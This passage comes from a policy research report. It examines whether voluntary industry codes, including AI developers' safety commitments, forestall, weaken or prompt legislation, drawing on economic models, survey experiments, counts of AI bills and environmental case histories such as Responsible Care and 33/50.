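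Enforcement also depends on who runs the commission. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on how the act applies to companies that market AI. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving users if it adjusts its system's output in areas such as hiring or lending without adequately telling them, even if it is trying to comply with a state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) warns that the proposal may leave companies unsure how to reconcile federal rules with state laws and their own commitments on responsible AI. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC has moved away from broad theories about AI and now concentrates on deception and other clear violations. Under that narrower approach, the FTC could still act against a company that plainly breaks a safety promise.

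The possibility of enforcement may discourage firms from promising much. After the November 2026 midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check them against what they were telling Congress and state attorneys general.

Courts can also use a code that a company never signed. Wildeford points out that judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers test for a certain danger, one that skips the test may be liable for the resulting harm. But a low standard across the industry could help a careless company defend itself.

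Existing law can therefore make a code stricter without a new statute, so opponents of a statute can argue that the promises are already enforceable. This argument is weak where the promises are vague or where a company can withdraw them before breaking them.

### When the law comes but is weaker

In Denicolò's model, a firm that moves early causes a stricter law. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) found that moving early can also produce a weaker law.

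In the paper's model, two firms sell products of different quality, where quality can mean low pollution. The government plans to set a minimum standard. An earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, explains that such a standard normally makes both firms improve their products and cut their prices. The public gains, but the firms' profits fall because their products become more alike and they compete harder on price.

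If the better firm can commit to a level of quality before the government sets the standard, the government chooses a weaker standard and the public is worse off. This is probably because a strict standard achieves less once the better firm's quality is fixed. It would still force the worse firm to improve, but it would no longer push the better one to stay ahead. Lutz and colleagues warn in particular about long delays between a legislature's decision to have a standard and the standard itself, since these give the better firm time to commit.

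A voluntary code can weaken a law even when it doesn't prevent one. Suppose legislators would have ordered an industry to cut its emissions by 50%, but the firms cut them by 20% on their own and the legislators settle for a law that requires 25%. The firms have avoided half the cut they would otherwise have had to make, even though the code may look as if it helped bring about the law, which copied its method and required a larger cut.

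Real cases are hard to classify for the same reason. Before Congress tightened the rules on appliances in 1987 and on air pollution in 1990, some firms had already gone beyond the existing standards. Denicolò quotes Lutz and colleagues, who found it hard to say whether these firms wanted to influence the new standards or were only preparing for them.

### From company policy to law in AI

Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, describes voluntary commitments as a normal stage on the way to regulation. In his account, airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and these later became the foundation for federal aviation rules. He expects AI to develop similarly. Individual companies write policies, governments and companies agree on broader commitments such as those made at the White House and in Seoul, and the practices that work become standard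 across the industry. If too few companies follow these practices, or if they prove inadequate, legislators can make them binding.

Legislators can also decline to pass a law, since nothing in the earlier stages forces them to act. A company that wants to avoid a law could support every stage except the last. The argument therefore holds only if demand for a law lasts while the voluntary practices mature.

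It also assumes there is enough time. Wildeford himself notes that aviation had decades to develop its standards, whereas AI systems sometimes go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. And it assumes that society can learn from accidents. His example is a Pennsylvania dam whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. The dam is also an awkward precedent for the gradual path, because a disaster produced the law.

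Competition could make a law more or less likely. Wildeford argues that companies which skip safety work can move faster and take market share, which pressures even careful companies to cut corners. That gives careful companies a reason to want a law that binds everyone, as in the models of Denicolò and Urpelainen, but they could also drop their own commitments.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Denicolò distinguishes signalling, in which firms' restraint triggers a law they welcome, from forestalling, in which firms restrain themselves to prevent a law they don't want. The strictness of the law and the reaction to a broken promise can also help distinguish the two.

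| | Forestalling: the law is averted or delayed | Forestalling: the law is weakened | Preparing the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The code appears when a law looks likely, and the bill then stalls | Firms commit before legislators or regulators settle the details, and a law follows | A law follows once the code has shown that compliance is affordable, or has failed |
| Strictness | No new duties while the code lasts | Less than legislators would otherwise have required, even if more than the code | At least as strict as without the code, and binding on firms that had done nothing |
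| Lobbying | Firms that follow the code oppose any law | Firms accept a law but try to keep it close to what they already do | Firms that already comply ask for a law, and their slower rivals oppose it |
| After a breach | Legislators revive the bill, if they notice | Little happens if the law requires less than the firm had promised | The case for a law gets stronger, and it passes sooner or with tougher penalties |

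## Do voluntary codes reduce support for legislation?

The economic models disagree about how a voluntary code affects demand for a law. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, people who see an industry cleaning up decide that a campaign is no longer worth the effort. In Denicolò's, a government that sees a firm comply early concludes that a law would be affordable, and passes one. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by telling a randomly chosen group about a voluntary programme and comparing their support for a law with that of people who weren't told.

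### A modest promise from a whole industry

For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of the conservation group Audubon. The experiments covered six environmental issues, and the proposed rules included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink and a complete ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. In all three groups, people who learned of a fairly modest voluntary programme were less inclined to seek a much stricter government rule. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined the programme.

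The breadth of a code, meaning the share of firms that join, seems to matter a great deal for its political effect. To see why breadth might work differently from depth, meaning how much each firm has to do, imagine ten factories that each emit 10 tonnes of a pollutant, and a bill that would make each of them cut 6 tonnes. Under a broad, shallow code, all ten cut 3 tonnes. Under a narrow, deep code, five cut 6 tonnes and the others do nothing. Both codes reduce emissions by 30 tonnes, and the bill would remove another 30.

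Under the narrow code, supporters of the bill can point to five factories that do nothing and five that have shown that a 6-tonne cut is feasible. Under the broad code, they have no laggards to point to, and no factory has shown it can cut more than 3 tonnes. The broad code is also cheaper for the industry if costs rise steeply with the size of the cut. If cutting *a* tonnes costs a factory *a*², as in the earlier bargaining example, the broad code costs 10 × 9 = 90 and the narrow one 5 × 36 = 180.

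An industry that wants to forestall a law should therefore prefer a code with weak requirements that apply to every firm. Weak requirements also help the industry get every firm to join despite the temptation to free-ride.

### One company and a law that copies it

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They started with two competing hypotheses. When a company changes its practices, people may decide that the private sector has the problem in hand and lose interest in a law. Or the change may draw their attention to a problem that they had not thought needed regulating. In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announcements by companies can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*,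 appear to have this result in mind when they mention a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. (ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance standards by which investors judge companies.)

It makes some sense that conservatives would react more, because a conservative who distrusts environmental campaigners may listen when a large company treats the same problem as real. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes a project on the same question, gives the example of an energy company that publicly recognises climate change and promises to cut its emissions. Its customers might then become more willing to accept both climate science and a climate law.

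The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would extend a company's existing policy to everyone, such as a ban on eggs from caged hens after a restaurant chain has stopped buying them. Such a law would require nothing more of the company, and the company's example suggests that others can comply. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules far stricter than the voluntary programme, so a respondent could see the programme as a reasonable compromise. Their strongest results also came from industry-wide programmes, whereas a single company's announcement does not cover its competitors.

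If this explanation is right, the same code would raise support for a bill that copies it and lower support for one that goes much further. That fits both patterns described earlier, in which codes forestall legislation or prepare the ground for it. But neither team varied the strictness of the law and the number of companies separately, so we can only guess which difference matters more.

### A replication with real companies

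Kim and colleagues tried to answer this question with two experiments on more than 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the American population. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, and used promises that companies had actually made.

The first experiment concerned bills that would add a refundable deposit to the price of plastic bottles. Some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Separately, some were told that Coca-Cola supported such a bill, some were told that it opposed one, and some were told nothing about its position. Both statements were true, because Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made the company look more moral and more credible, but did not make people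 more likely to follow its advice on the bill.

For the second experiment, the researchers chose conditions that should have made opinions easy to change. They returned to neonicotinoids, an issue few people have firm views about and the one on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest drop in support. They described Walmart's efforts to protect bees, added praise from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation so that opposing it would feel acceptable. Support for regulation was slightly higher among people who had read about Walmart than among those who had not, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers compared each person's own answers with and without the information, the increase was about 5 points.

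Two opposing changes in belief may explain this small effect. Participants who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought so supported the rules more. But those who read about Walmart also thought the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought that supported the rules less. This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers could randomly assign the information but not the beliefs. People who think a problem is nearly solved may have supported regulation less to begin with.

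Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and that result was only marginally significant. This seriously weakens the claim that broad codes greatly reduce public demand for laws. It does not quite refute it, because the replication asked the same people repeatedly, and people may want to stay consistent with an answer they have just given.

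The replication also covered only the general public. Kim and colleagues say that their studies provide little evidence on whether a code helps a company that lobbies regulators directly, or whether it persuades activists to press companies instead of legislators. Malhotra and colleagues did find an effect among activists and officials. Those groups matter disproportionately because they follow what industries promise, and most voters do not. If one voter in ten hears about a code, and support among those voters falls by 5 points, overall support falls by half a point. A code that led a few environmental groups to drop a campaign could hurt a bill much more.

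### How legislators react

Druckman and Valdes (2019), in *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, surveyed more than 500 state legislators and legislative staff. "Private politics" is the practice of pressing companies directly to change instead of asking the government to act. Each participant read one of three emails about the minimum wage. One concerned private politics, one ordinary public politics, and the third served as a comparison. Participants then rated how likely they were to reply, to sponsor a bill to raise their state's minimum wage, and to move their own position towards an increase.

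The results in the article's appendix are mixed. Participants who read about private politics were less likely to reply to the email and less likely to change their position than those who read about public politics. They also expected voters to give the legislature less credit if wages rose, which could plausibly make a politician lose interest whether or not the problem had been solved. But when they did reply, they were more likely to mention legislation, and on average they were no less willing to sponsor a bill than participants who read the comparison email.

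That average combines different responses by party. The appendix's estimates imply that for a white man aged 45 to 54 who is not a Republican, the email about private politics raised the chance of being at least slightly likely to sponsor a bill by about 19 percentage points, and the email about public politics raised it by about 11. For a Republican of the same race, sex and age, the baseline chance was about 3%. It rose to about 10% with the public politics email and fell to about 2% with the private politics email. That drop is too small to mean much, but the difference between the parties' responses to private politics is statistically significant.

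The apparent conflict with Dana and Nadler, whose conservatives seem to have been the ones corporate action won over, may come from what participants read. The legislators read about a campaign aimed at companies, while Dana and Nadler's participants read about companies that had changed. A conservative may find a company's decision persuasive and still dislike the activists who demanded it.

The minimum wage experiment also provides little evidence about the main way a code might forestall a law. Participants were asked what would follow if the group brought about a change in wages, so none had been told that employers had already raised them. Legislators who thought employers had dealt with low pay might have answered quite differently.

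Some other evidence suggests that politicians are hard to sway. In a study of 514 elected local politicians, *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism*, Poliquin and Hou (2023) found that telling politicians that chief executives supported particular police reforms had no effect on their views. However, supporting a reform is much easier for an executive than changing how a company operates, and most politicians had presumably already made up their minds about police reform.

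### From a survey to a real bill

Most of these experiments ask people to read a short text and give an opinion they don't have to act on. This leaves out the time and money that campaigning takes, on which Maxwell and colleagues' model depends. A survey could therefore find unchanged support for a bill even if a voluntary code has made people less willing to write to a legislator about it.

For *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), researchers offered people in Switzerland the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a national referendum on a climate law. They wanted to see whether people who had done something for the climate with their savings would feel less need for the law. The researchers measured political donations as well as voting intentions, and found that the offer did not reduce support. If anything, it raised support slightly, and a repeat in Britain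 gave similar results. In an earlier version of the paper, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) report a representative sample of 2,051 people and say the findings agree with how Swiss people actually voted and invested.

This result held while both sides of the referendum were campaigning, so it reflects exposure to arguments that a survey usually leaves out. But people invest in a fund themselves, which may make them feel committed to a cause in a way that an oil company's promise would not.

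In a fight over a real bill, opponents would repeatedly cite the voluntary code, and supporters would point out the code's loopholes. The Coca-Cola experiment suggests that a company's good works do little to make it more persuasive when it opposes a bill. Opposing arguments also don't necessarily reduce support for AI rules. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025, 74% still favoured work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons after being given the strongest arguments on each side.

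An experiment that measures opinions a few minutes after people read about a code will probably overstate how long a weak code can hold off a law. Participants judge the code when companies have just made a promise and nobody has broken it. Years later there may have been a spill, or a newspaper may have found that half the signatories never complied. Such events are harder to build into an experiment, but studies of real legislation can cover longer periods.

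### Support for AI legislation

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how support for AI legislation changes when people learn what the companies have promised. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries. Participants judged possible ways of regulating AI, with features varied at random to show how much each one matters to people. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but trust in technology firms had no significant association with support.

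American polls show the same preference. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Respondents had to choose between two options on each question. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 43% of adults think the rules AI companies have proposed for their own industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% think they are mainly designed to protect the public.

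These polls make it unlikely that many people regard company promises as a good substitute for a law. The promises could still make a law seem less urgent, since someone who prefers required review may be content to wait while voluntary review goes on. Opinions about AI rules do seem to respond to good news. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. News about safety commitments could have the same effect, though companies that make these commitments are admitting there is a problem, whereas the environmental messages gave people reason to think the problem was smaller.

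The environmental experiments suggest that the companies' example might increase support for a bill that required developers to publish the safety frameworks they already have, since it would resemble the laws in Dana and Nadler's studies. A bill that let a regulator stop the release of a dangerous model would go well beyond most of what companies have promised, and the commitment most likely to weaken support for it would be a modest one signed by every leading developer. This is one reason it matters who signed the 2026 White House accord. An experiment could test these predictions fairly cheaply by varying how many developers had signed and how much they had promised, and asking each participant about both bills. The most useful participants would be legislative staff and campaigners, since they are the people likely to have read the commitments.

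## How can anyone tell whether a code stopped a law that would have passed?

Survey experiments can show whether a code changes what people say about a bill. To show that a code stopped a law, researchers also need to know what would have happened to the law without the code. Nobody can observe that, so they have to estimate it from other cases or from evidence about the decision itself.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

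Comparing how often laws pass with and without an industry code does not show whether the code stopped a law, because industries tend to adopt codes when they expect one.

Suppose a legislature faces 100 issues. If the industry does nothing, a law has a 60% chance of passing on each of 40 high-threat issues and a 5% chance on each of the other 60. Industries adopt codes on 30 of the high-threat issues and nowhere else, and each code halves the chance of a law.

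| | Issues | Laws that pass, on average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threat, code | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| High threat, no code | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Low threat, no code | 60 | 3 | 5% |

Codes halve the chance of a law, yet laws pass on 30% of the issues with a code and on about 13% of those without one (9 of 70). Comparing only these two figures would wrongly suggest that codes more than double the chance. Comparing high-threat issues with each other gives the right answer, but requires some way to measure the threat.

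Comparing industries with and without codes can also overstate how well codes prevent laws. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms may give up on restraint and fight the law if the public can organise very easily. If industries have no code when the threat of a law is strongest, laws will be common where there is no code, and codes will appear to have stopped bills that were never likely to pass.

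Comparing the same issue before and after a code can miss part of the code's effect, which may begin before the code exists. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the mere possibility of self-regulation causes delay because the regulator waits to see whether firms will act.

Most bills also fail whatever the industry does. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills in American state legislatures that year, of which 144 (12%) became law, compared with 99 of 634 (16%) in 2024. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked a narrower set of 210 bills that could affect private companies and found that around 9% passed. In Congress, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A bill with a 10% chance of passing will fail nine times out of ten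 even if an industry code has no effect on it.

Sorting bills into those that passed and those that failed also misses delay and weakening. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder bill by the same senator a year later. A researcher who ended a study in 2024 would have recorded a blocked law, but could have recorded a delayed and weakened one by continuing through 2025. To measure the weakening, a researcher would have to compare the final law with the one that would otherwise have passed. The first draft is a poor substitute for the latter because sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get.

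### Using a proxy for the threat

Firms rarely publish their estimates of how likely a law is, so researchers use a measurable proxy that should rise and fall with the threat. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of environmental groups, because a campaign for a law should be easier to organise where more people already belong to such groups. They found that between 1988 and 1992, firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more in American states where the groups had more members.

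This supports the theory's claim that firms restrain themselves when they feel threatened, but it doesn't test the claim that restraint averts laws, because the study measured pollution and not legislation. The result could have been the same if legislators had ignored the reductions, or if the reductions had convinced them that a stricter law was affordable.

To test the second half, a researcher would need states that faced the same threat but whose firms restrained themselves to different degrees, for reasons unrelated to politics. For example, a cheap substitute for a toxic solvent might suit the factories in one state but not those in another. But a cheap substitute would also make a law less costly, so the researcher could not tell whether legislators were reacting to the firms' restraint or to the lower cost.

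Even the first half is weaker than it looks, because membership of environmental groups may reflect more than the threat of a new law. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found weak evidence that plants in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, faced more enforcement actions under existing law. Firms there had a reason to pollute less even if they expected no new law.

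Researchers can also study a single industry, which avoids comparing, for example, chemical plants with printers. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2008) examines a voluntary programme and the threat of regulation in metal finishing. But if a threat affects every firm in the industry at once, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changed in the same years.

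### Do authorities reward restraint?

Innes and Sam studied whether the authorities enforced an existing law, the Clean Air Act, less strictly against firms that joined the 33/50 programme. These firms had promised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they would cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The EPA had said that joining would not lead to less strict enforcement, and called the programme "enforcement neutral".

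The data covered 319 firms with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

Firms that joined then received less scrutiny. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995, membership had reduced a plant's chance of being inspected in a given year by 26%. In a second model, which counts inspections, the reduction was 37%. The chance of an enforcement action was 44% lower, but the estimates for 1993 and 1994 were much smaller and not statistically significant.

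The raw figures show why the study needed both a comparison group and data from before the programme. The share of members' plants that inspectors visited in a year fell only slightly, from 32.3% before the programme to 30.2% during it, while the share for other firms' plants rose from 25.4% to 28.2%. The figures from the programme years alone would suggest that membership attracted inspectors.

Members were also much larger than other firms, so the estimates adjust for size, earlier pollution and past violations. Innes and Sam checked whether unmeasured differences between the two groups distorted the inspection results and found no sign that they did.

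This is good evidence that authorities ease off when firms volunteer, but it may not carry over to legislation. An inspector who skips a cooperative plant has more time for the others, and only the firm that cooperated benefits. When legislators drop a bill, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing.

The study could find these effects because inspections are common. It had 5,703 observations, each covering one plant for one year. A study of whether codes stop laws will usually have far fewer.

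### Following bills and comparing places

Researchers can study legislation directly with a survival model, a method used in medicine to study how long patients live. They record when each bill was introduced and when it passed or died, then estimate whether its monthly chance of passing changed after a code took effect. This method can detect delay and include bills that are still pending. It works best if codes on different subjects began at different times, since otherwise anything else that happened when the codes began could explain the change.

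The method misses bills that legislators never introduced because a code already existed. It can also count a law as a success for the bill's supporters even if little of the original bill remains. Connecticut's SB 2, for example, began as a broad framework for high-risk AI systems. According to Gluck and colleagues, the state senate passed a much reduced version that focused on transparency, and that version did not become law. If it had, a simple survival model would have recorded only that the bill passed.

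Another method is to compare similar places with and without a code. This is hardly possible for AI safety, because a developer's framework generally covers its models wherever people use them, so no American state can serve as the place without a code. States also copy each other's laws, so New York is not a case independent of California. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that a later amendment would make it nearly identical to California's law.

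With only 50 states, one state can also account for much of a result. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) examined whether federal pressure had discouraged states from regulating AI. By 1 July, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. An executive order in December 2025 had told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, so one might expect the states with the most money at stake to hold back.

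The averages fit that expectation. States without new AI laws had an average of $920.9 million in broadband funding, and states with them had $742.2 million. But observers widely expected California to pass an AI law later in the year. Moving it to the other group would lower the average for states without laws to $873.7 million and raise the average for states with them to $779.6 million, which removes almost half of the gap. (Brennen's article gives these two new averages the wrong way round.)

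### How many bills would it take?

Suppose a code cuts a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 10%, which would be a large effect. A researcher compares bills considered under a code with bills considered without one. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none, and at least an 80% chance of finding the real one. (This second figure is the test's "power".) The number of bills needed in each group is roughly

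*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two chances of passing, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p₁* = 0.2 and *p₂* = 0.1, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196. A slightly more precise formula gives 199, so the study needs about 200 bills in each group, or 400 in all.

Far fewer than 400 bills have dealt with frontier AI safety. In Gluck and colleagues' count for 2025, 2.9% of bills fell under frontier or foundation models and 5.4% under AI safety. That makes about 20 at most, and some bills, such as California's SB 53, fell under both headings. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name eight frontier bills in six other states in early 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, adds SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 315. The total is about 30, even with some double counting.

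Thirty bills would be too few to detect a code's effect, even if the code blocked every bill. Suppose 3 of 15 bills pass without a code and none of 15 pass with one. If chance alone determined which three bills passed, all three would fall in the same group about 22% of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant.

The real groups are even less suitable for comparison because there are almost no frontier bills from a time without voluntary commitments. All six state bills that CSIS compares came after the White House commitments of July 2023.

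A researcher could compare frontier bills with other AI bills, such as those on chatbots or hiring. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026. But even with unlimited bills for comparison, the study would need a little over 100 frontier bills. It would also have to assume that the two kinds of bill would have fared alike without the code.

Copied bills increase the number of bills the study needs because they are not separate pieces of evidence. Massachusetts's S. 2630, for example, reproduces the text that California adopted. If bills came in groups of five, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.25, the study would need twice as many bills as it would if their outcomes were independent.

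AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. Three laws from about 30 bills is 10%, close to the rate for AI bills in general. This gives no sign that frontier bills are less likely to pass than other AI bills, but with so few bills, the underlying chance of passing could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

### Evidence about a single decision

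Because there are so few AI bills, the evidence has to come mostly from close study of particular decisions. Historians and political scientists trace such decisions through drafts, votes, letters and statements. For example, CSIS found that a requirement for outside evaluation was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but was missing from the final text. A researcher can search the short period between those versions for who asked for the requirement's removal, and whether they argued that companies were already having their models tested.

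Without that kind of detail, even a clear pattern can have several explanations. CSIS reports that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Legislators may have decided that the companies' existing practice made the stricter bills unnecessary, or they may have found text in it that they could use. It may also be that modest bills simply pass more easily.

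Some documents are much more informative than others. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 30% chance that a code decided a governor's veto, and then finds that the veto message cites the code. Governors might cite a code in 60% of the vetoes it decided, but also in 40% of those it didn't, because it makes a respectable excuse. The citation should then raise the historian's estimate only to about 39%.

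A private memo recording that the governor would have signed the bill if there had been no code would be much stronger evidence. If such a memo turns up in 10% of cases where the code was decisive and in 1% of the others, finding one raises the probability that the code was decisive from 30% to about 81%. Failing to find one lowers it only to about 28%, because such memos are rare even when the code was decisive.

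Companies' internal papers are often the best evidence of motive. A plan written before the code can show which law the company expected, how likely it thought the law was, and what it hoped the code would achieve. But such papers usually become public only through a lawsuit, a leak or an official investigation, which can take decades and may release only part of the record. They are also weaker evidence of what the code achieved, because a lobbyist who reports that it stopped a bill may be trying to justify next year's budget.

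### A checklist for single cases

Four questions help in judging whether a code stopped a particular law:

1. Was the law close to passing before the code? Good signs include a majority of declared votes, a formally proposed rule, or a promise to sign from the governor. If the bill was already stuck in committee, there is little for the code to explain.
2. Did the people who made the decision cite the code? A private remark usually counts for more than a press release. If a full record of their discussions never mentions the code, it probably mattered little.
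3. Did their position change after the code? A legislator who always opposed the bill and later praises the code was not persuaded by it. The relevant date is when decision-makers first learned that a code was likely, which may be months before companies signed it.
4. Would other causes have been enough? An election, a lobbying campaign or a threat to federal funding can stop a bill without any code. The code may still have helped, but then one cannot say that the law would have passed without it.

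If a law passed in a weaker form, the same questions apply to the clause that disappeared.

The American telecoms regulator's rule on "bill shock" does well on the first three, because the regulator had formally proposed it and put it on hold only after the wireless industry revised its code. The main doubt is whether the rule would have survived the industry's opposition if the industry had not revised its code.

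The Clinton administration's energy taxes are weak evidence that a voluntary code stopped a law, because they had already failed when its voluntary climate programmes began, and the opposition was probably strong enough to defeat them without those programmes.

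## What happened to the laws that environmental agreements were meant to avert?

Environmental agreements from the late 1980s and the 1990s are old enough to check whether firms kept their promises and whether governments passed laws anyway. Four have long records: two American programmes on toxic chemicals, a German declaration on carbon dioxide and a European agreement on cars. A law followed in most of these cases. They differ more in how long the law took and how much it required of the participating firms.

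### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

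The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution level that companies had to meet. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

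The association had existed since 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. One researcher who read its formerly confidential papers concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off new rules. If so, the code came too late to stop the most important one. President George H. W. Bush had proposed a major revision of the Clean Air Act that summer, and Congress passed it in 1990. It required plants to match the pollution controls of the cleanest plants in their line of business. Section 112(r), which Coglianese and Nash (2006) discuss alongside Responsible Care in *Management-Based Strategies*, dealt with chemical accidents. The code may still have softened the detailed rules that regulators wrote in the following years.

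It also did not make members cut pollution faster than other firms. King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than their peers to begin with. After 1990, the rest of the industry sped up its reductions while members continued at their old pace.

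In the simpler comparisons, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between plants and between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The study gives fairly good evidence that the code did not help and only weak evidence that it did harm. Over the same years, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, which on its own would have made Responsible Care look like a success. Michael Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

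The firms that joined may have been ones that would have struggled to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins as a whole, so conditions at one plant can bring another into the programme. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Using membership that arose in this way, they estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress.

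The method assumes that developing a cleaner process at a plant in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up a plant in Louisiana, which is debatable when both have the same owner. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. Most of its estimates showed no effect, and several showed increases of 7–9%. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

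The code has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, estimated only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would save $180 million a year. Members may simply have followed the parts of the code that were in their own interest, since an explosion costs a company money and makes the news, while few people outside the industry notice a slow leak of solvent.

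Critics had long said that Responsible Care needed outside checks, and from 2005 the association required every member to have its management system certified by an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other firms across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. These results count against Andrew King's view that outside verification helped the programme to achieve its promise. A likely reason for them is that an auditor can only check what a code requires. If the code asks for a plan to reduce waste, the auditor checks that the plan exists, not whether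 waste has fallen.

### How much did 33/50 achieve?

Unlike Responsible Care, the 33/50 programme had numerical targets. In 1991 the EPA began inviting companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. In its final record, the EPA (1999) reported that national releases had fallen by 40% in 1992, by 50% in 1994, a year ahead of the target, and by 55% in 1995.

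However, the baseline year was three years before the first invitations went out. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 40% of the reductions made by then had taken place before the programme existed. Companies that never joined accounted for 26%. (These two groups overlap, so they do not add up to 66%.)

The EPA's final figures allow a rough estimate of what the programme added. They are in millions of pounds:

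| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Change from 1990 to 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 743 | 338 | −55% |
| Non-participants | 562 | 522 | 335 | −36% |
| Total | 1,496 | 1,265 | 672 | −47% |

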